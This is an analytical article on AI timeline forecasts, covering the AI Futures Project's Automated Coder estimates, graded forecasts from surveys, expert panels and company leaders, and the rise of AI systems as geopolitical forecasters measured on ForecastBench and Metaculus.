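*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, after the forecaster adjusted the model's output by judgment.

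| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

| Update | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The new model expects less help from AI before full automation. Lifland adds about a year and a half for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. |
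| April 2026 | Time horizons grew faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowers the horizon he requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. |
| August 2026 | Two new methods agree with the old one. Kokotajlo moves one month earlier because of how AI 2027 is faring. Lifland still adds time for mistakes and data. Halstead, forecasting for the first time, finds the model's output overconfident and widens it. |

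Lifland's December date is uncertain by a few months, since the April update describes it as early 2032.

In April, after new data that included METR's new version of its test, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement from three years to one, which was more of a judgment. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half. It would remove less time if doublings are already getting shorter.

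### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August the group wanted a measure easier than a time horizon to connect to the Automated Coder, and it chose coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo had said in December that he would prefer to extrapolate uplift if good data existed.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, the extra speed. If this doubles every *T* months, the wait until uplift reaches a level *U* from today's level *u* is

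*T* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, until May 2028. The next table shows how the date changes when one of these estimates is changed at a time.

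| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 10 months | early 2030 |
| Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The highest estimate of today's uplift comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The two lowest are the ends of the range that METR found in an experiment. METR considers that range too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Using the survey's estimate instead of METR's lowest moves the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder two and a half years earlier.

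The evidence for the growth rate is weaker. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so the extra speed rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model used in the second survey was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. But the 1.25 is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from asking different people and averaging differently. The group also assumes that staff overestimate their uplift by a fairly steady amount. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of 5 months, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

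One reader objected more basically that making human programmers much faster does not show that a company could do without them. If people still had to do one essential task, the company would need them however large the uplift. The full model addresses this by estimating what share of coding tasks AI can do. It assumes that this share eventually reaches 100%, which may be right but can't be confirmed from an uplift trend.

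The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and assume five- to sevenfold growth. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Because the method ties revenue to AI ability instead of the calendar, it can predict slower growth if fewer data centres open. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models.

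Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and they run through the same simulation, differing mainly in how they set the ability that an Automated Coder needs. AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his numbers.

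### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo's other evidence came from comparing AI 2027 with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 100% means a measure reached each level when the scenario predicted it would. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which is a pace of one third by the simplest calculation.

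The overall figure depends on how the group combines such results. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the result from averaging within categories first, 58% to 66%, although it made the scenario look worse.

In August the estimate rose to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. To turn a pace into a date, he stretches the time between publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027:

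2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

This puts the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At a pace of 65% the date is the end of 2027, and at 60% it is early 2028. The rise since February doesn't necessarily mean AI sped up, because the group also changed its method. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the scenario's worst misses, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had been mostly accurate.

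A pace below 100% can still be faster than Jurkovic and Lifland expected. Medians in the middle of 2028 and 2030, like those they gave for the superhuman coder in 2025, correspond to paces of about 54% and 33%. Events in 2025 moved faster than those forecasts implied.

The grade for the time horizon forecast depends heavily on what the actual growth is compared with. The 80% horizon grew at 104% of the expected pace when compared with a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but at only 66% when compared with the graph that titotal had criticised, which was the only one of the two that most readers had seen in April 2025.

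By AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift was furthest behind, at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Second Thoughts, a publication that discusses AI forecasts, points to this figure and objects that the 65% rests mainly on benchmark scores and data centres instead of real-world ability. AI Futures Project explains that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, uplift had reached roughly the level that the scenario assumed at the start. This is a serious miss because faster research drives everything that happens in the scenario in 2027.

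The group also graded the story, and thought that its account of 2025, with useful but expensive and unreliable AI agents, had held up well but its account of mid-2026 had not. China had not merged its AI projects, as far as the group could tell, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not secure against the criminal hackers and insiders that OpenBrain's defences could stop in the story.

Forecasters who publish their predictions and grade them in public deserve credit, but they still choose which predictions to count, how to average them, and what value to use when nobody has measured the outcome, as with uplift. Some predictions in AI 2027 were also easy because they were made in early 2025 about mid-2025. Comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's makes sense only if events follow the same path, faster or slower. Nobody has yet tested the part of that path in which AI takes over AI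 research.

### Can these forecasts fail?

The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and the next revision followed on 10 November. Lifland's median went from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to January 2030, although the later dates are for the easier milestone. Revisions in both directions could mean that the forecasters were responding to evidence, or that they were adjusting a loose model to fit their latest impressions.

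The strongest evidence that Kokotajlo responded to new information is that he said in advance what would change his mind. In December he wrote that he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing at the recent pace, though he thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. He also said that revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for an earlier date. By April, time horizons had kept growing quickly and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, and he moved his dates earlier. He was less consistent about private information he had in December. He expected it to bring his dates forward but waited for more information before acting on it, which made his next revision partly predictable.

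The models are also flexible enough that very different measurements could count as being on track with AI 2027. The old and new models each have a version that follows its schedule. For the end of 2026, the old one implies a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success and the new one about a year, a difference of roughly four doublings.

In August the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, although the published notes implied the opposite. The condition is reasonable, since a delay caused by a new law wouldn't show that a technical forecast was wrong. But if governments or companies slow development, people will disagree about whether a missed date counts against the forecast.

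The probabilities can still be scored. In August Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave just over 50%. If development is not held back and none exists by then, Kokotajlo's Brier score on that question will be 0.81 and Lifland's about 0.26. Lifland's full distribution is harder to discredit because his 80% interval runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

The simple uplift calculation can be tested earlier. With Kokotajlo's numbers, AI should make programmers at the leading companies three times as fast by January 2027, five times by June and nine times by November. An experiment could show whether those figures are far too high, if enough programmers agree to do some of their work without AI.

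## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Nobody has yet measured uplift well enough to score Kokotajlo's numbers, but many simpler forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be scored. The forecasters range from AI enthusiasts to sceptical economists, so the groups can be compared.

### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, asked people to predict what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers a year later with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through the newsletter or on X. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than most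 to expect too much of 2025.

The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
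| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and far better than those in the contests of 2021 and 2022, but some of the accuracy was luck. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the result among those made before o3 and about 10% above it among those made afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

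Many respondents argued that the Cybench tasks were hard but didn't check how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test. Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising until the benchmark was nearly saturated, and Epoch AI is not sure why this didn't happen.

Revenue was the biggest miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the companies were earning about $6.4 billion, annualized. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, and applying this to the later figure gives

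6.4 × (16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ $21.8 billion

On a logarithmic scale, the old figure therefore accounts for about half the miss, and growth that almost nobody expected accounts for the rest. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents wrote that they were extending a trend of two- to threefold annual growth.

Forecasters did no better than a coin toss on OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help with such weapons to someone with only basic training. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gave the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question.

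About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. Depending on the question, 58% to 87% of these intervals contained the result, with revenue the worst. That is respectable for AI questions. Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals, and on a question about programming contests, these were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could turn out to be right (Carlini, 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*). The respondents who chose to give intervals in AI Digest's survey may have been more careful than the rest.

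Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that would arise by chance 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate. A year of benchmark results therefore does little to show which group is right about HLMI. People can also agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are less informative about it.

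### The LEAP panel

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament, recruited a more representative group for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Members of the public also answer the questions. The three-year panel began in mid-2025 and receives new questions every month.

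Because the same people keep answering, a change in the median reflects a change of mind, whereas in the surveys of AI researchers it could also reflect a change in the sample. Sarma and colleagues hope this will also show which experts respond best to new evidence. In the only such comparison so far, FRI asked in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards, 8 is one like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed.

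On narrower questions, the panel has mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Only 23% of its experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most but forecast a score of only 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. At the start of 2025, AI Digest's volunteers had predicted 40% for the end of that year, so they did much better than the panel, which answered months later with more information.

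The next table gives other forecasts that have come due or nearly so.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | – | – | at least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May |
| First 80% horizon of 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July |

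LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems that its makers replace every few months, so two accurate scores can differ. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. The median expert had not expected that score until the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which must be a different result. That score would match solving eight of 15 problems, but it could also come from another quarter's problems or include easier ones.

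Even the 33% is a rough measure of ability. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. Their forecast was about three problems too low, which is a smaller error than the five years of progress that the dates suggest.

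The forecasts of the 80% time horizon were unluckily timed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel began answering on 20 April, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched the other two groups' forecasts.

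The experts' answers also fit together badly. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means a doubling about every 216 days:

log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings in 255 days

Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.23 doublings, or about 267 days at the experts' rate. AI would then reach eight hours in September 2027, but the experts' median answer was 2030. They may have expected a slowdown, or doubted that METR could still measure such long tasks. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 fits better with their other answer.

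### What the panel means by AGI in 2050

In the same survey, the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

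The date is also conditional. FRI first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. Only then did it ask for a year, assuming that this happens. The experts' conditional answers reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 50% = 40%

and it reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, around 2057. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

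Panellists were predicting how the panel would vote, and such questions are easy to misread. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for correcting its account of an earlier question of this kind, and titotal wrote a full explanation of the error. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* criticises a question that offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 but no option to reject all three.

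The same panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, and FRI says that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI systems. But the panel's members disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Some of those experts were right about FrontierMath, and their AGI dates would be more informative than moving the whole panel's 2050 median earlier.

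### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared all these groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

He made five formal forecasts on the panel. Three had intervals that contained the result, and the other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought in percentage points instead of log-odds, and so underestimated what a rise from 2% to 4% implied.

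Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, but he may have overcorrected in places. Before METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, he estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's 80% horizon would be about six hours, twice the measured value. He also predicted that the leading companies would reach $225 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Reaching that from $100 billion in July would require growth of about sevenfold a year, roughly the rate in the first half of the year.

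His ranking fits the forecasts of 2025 better than those of 2026. In the spring survey, the superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon. In 2022 they had expected slower progress than any other group, and the panel's importance scale suggests that their views have changed the most since then.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had assumed that AI would be much worse at finding new ideas than at solving hard problems with known answers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has not yet been validated. In his late November 2026 newsletter, *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann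 Hypothesis, and that Anthropic has cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If either result stands, the experts' Brier score on their question is 0.16 and Todd's on his is 0.86. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

### Were company leaders only slightly early?

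Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes between six and 18 months. Their dated predictions give the rule mixed support.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the 90% prediction had come true even on the most charitable reading, that he meant only his own company. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, also judges him probably wrong but allows that the real share might have been quite high. Todd's rule describes this kind of miss, in which a forecast gets the direction right but the date too early.

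Predictions about AI at work did worse. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). Companies did start using agents, but few could point to a material change. In April 2025 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, expected AI employees with their own memories, job roles and company logins within a year. Futurism called him "dead wrong" a year later in *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026). Futurism is a hostile source, but it is right that such employees had not become a normal part of big companies.

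Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was clearly wrong. Nearly a year after his deadline, the best models still could not do Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's, Altman's and Amodei's predictions as missed. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its results are weak evidence of how often company leaders are right in general.

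Two of Amodei's larger predictions are nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's forecast that AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The mathematical results support that forecast in one discipline. In January 2026, in remarks reproduced on rkinas's personal site, Amodei said that models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so even January 2027, the later end of that range, looks too early.

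Other statements can't be scored. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports Altman's remark that AGI was "coming into view", which is compatible with any date.

Todd's rule therefore works for some measures of what AI can do but fails for its effects on companies. It also multiplies the predicted wait by up to three, which matters little for a prediction six months ahead but turns a prediction of AGI in three years into one of AGI in three to nine years. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's original article, argued that chief executives' forecasts shouldn't count as evidence because hype is part of their job. Chief executives do have that incentive, but they also see unreleased models, and most people with less to gain made less accurate forecasts about mathematics and revenue.

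### Jobs and growth

The leaders were most clearly wrong about employment. In 2025 Altman warned that entire categories of jobs could vanish, and Amodei said half of entry-level white-collar jobs were at risk. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. Another study found that coders' and writers' troubles began before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started them, though it may have worsened them since.

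People with a year of experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023, but only about 7% in late 2025. LEAP's experts expect the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some of them blame AI for the drop and others blame the wider economy, and we can't tell who is right from the share alone.

Like most forecasters, Todd had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. Adoption was a little faster than expected. AI assisted about 4.1% of American work hours in November 2024. Most of the panel predicted that the share would be almost unchanged at the end of 2025, at 4%, but it rose to 5.7%. If it keeps rising at that rate in log-odds, it will reach about 23% by the end of 2030, not far above the median expert's prediction of 18%.

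### AI as normal technology

The best-known explanation for the gap between test scores and economic effects comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and computers. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it. A normal technology in this sense can still be important, since electricity changed almost everything.

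Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new technology has to pass through several stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor, for example, gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well, especially where mistakes are dangerous and firms have to move carefully.

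The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between performance on tests and performance at work. AI systems that lead benchmarks still do poorly on long, messy tasks inside companies, and Naam argues that this gap is widening. The lack of large effects on jobs also fits their view, but it is weak evidence because Todd predicted the same thing while arguing that AGI might arrive by 2030. The two views differ about the 2030s, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change and Todd thinks change could be abrupt.

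Revenue growth is harder to explain for those who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A factory owner needed new wiring and often a new building to use electricity well, but a company can buy an AI model over its existing internet connection. That is a good reason to think AI's early adoption will be faster than electricity's, though it doesn't show that the later stages will be fast. Even $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and much of the recent growth came from one company, Anthropic, whose growth may slow as it runs out of customers to win from competitors.

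The mathematical results don't test the theory very well, because a proof is finished once it is correct and using it doesn't require a company to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and this prediction is easier to check.

| Type of question | Direction of error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in 2025 (AI Digest) | Mixed, with the largest miss too slow | Respondents mostly extended recent trends, but many did not for Cybench |
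| FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro (LEAP) | Much too slow | Doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would last; thinking in percentage points |
| Famous mathematical problems | Much too slow, if the proofs hold | Belief that new ideas are far harder for AI than difficult exercises |
| AI company revenue | Too slow | Old starting figures and Anthropic's unusually fast growth |
| Share of work that AI assists | Slightly too slow | Expecting no change |
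| Public concern about technology | Too fast | Respondents who follow AI closely overestimated how much others do |
| Company leaders on coding, agents and jobs | Too fast | Commercial incentives; assuming that firms would quickly use what AI can do |
| GDP and total employment | Little error so far, except among company leaders | Most forecasters expected adoption to take longer than this |

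## AI systems as forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. In 2024 the best AI systems forecast world events about as well as untrained members of the public. By late 2026 they were roughly level with professional forecasters, though nobody had shown that they were clearly better. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the AI startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

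### How a forecasting system works

Most of these systems consist of an ordinary language model and a program, called a scaffold, that guides the model through a series of research steps. In the system built by Cassi, a British startup, the model first splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It then collects recent material and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date. Several models each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

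Metaculus uses a simpler method for the bots it runs itself. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario leading to each possible outcome. More elaborate systems also look for base rates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that people often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can find historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast. He works with Preseen, another startup. Its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

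Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. The system assigned parts of the research to three helper models, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its explanation was that several unlikely things would all have to happen. For example, researchers would need treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, and people would have to use them regularly to avoid a mild illness. The forecast cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two AI systems may use the same underlying models and read the same web pages, so their answers may not be fully independent.

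### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Every question is about something that hasn't happened yet, so the answer can't have been in a model's training data. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as stock prices or counts of protests. One such question might be whether Niger will have at least 10% more protests than this month by a certain date. A new round starts every two weeks.

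In the first round, in July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had a score of 0.121. The best AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even with access to the current market forecasts, and 0.136 without them.

The superforecasters have not taken part since, and newer models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. For market questions, it uses the market's error. For the others, it uses a statistical model that separates the effect of the question from the skill of the forecaster. For example, two AIs might both score 0.12 when a typical forecaster would have scored 0.08 on the first AI's questions and 0.16 on the second's. The first AI then did 0.04 worse than the typical forecaster,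 and the second did 0.04 better.

This adjustment works best when forecasters have answered many of the same questions. The superforecasters and recent models have no questions in common, so comparing them depends on a chain of older models that share some questions with each side. The comparison becomes less reliable as the chain gets longer.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued linearly, AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match them, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected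 one or two.

The trend proved to be a good predictor. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system did best, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put it at least this far behind about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it, because a noisy comparison can miss a real difference.

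Another problem with market questions is that an AI can do well by copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and it repeated them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. In July 2026 Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. But the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a system can improve on the market price.

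AI does better on the automatically generated questions, which have no market price to copy. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions. Forecasters do well on them mostly by looking up a lot of data and working out how often something happens, which computers are good at. Even on these questions, a simple rule is hard to beat. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared several AI methods with a rule that used the crowd's forecast for market questions and past frequencies for the rest. Only the paper's own method did significantly better than the rule overall.

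Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. It has an obvious commercial interest, and its complaint about teamwork is overstated, since the superforecasters could discuss the questions for about half of the nine-day exercise. But the age of the human scores is a serious weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

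### Leaks in tests on past questions

Live tests are slow, so developers also try their systems on old questions while hiding everything published after the questions were asked. This lets them change one instruction and immediately see whether the forecasts improve.

The answers can leak in several ways. Developers may be wrong about when a model's training data ends, and later stages of training can add newer facts. A search for old articles can also return a page that someone has since updated. Leaks on a minority of questions are enough to mislead. Suppose a system would honestly score 0.101, as GPT-4.5 did, but scores 0 whenever the answer leaks. If leaks affect a fifth of typical questions, its score falls to

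0.8 × 0.101 ≈ 0.081

which equals the superforecasters' score without any improvement in skill. *Agentic Forecasting* uses four layers of protection against leaks, but a test on future questions avoids the problem altogether.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs live contests between AI bots and ten of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their strong records. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. The table gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

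| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The bots improved between 2025 and 2026 by much more than the uncertainty in the scores. The 95% interval for their score was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but the overall result was close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

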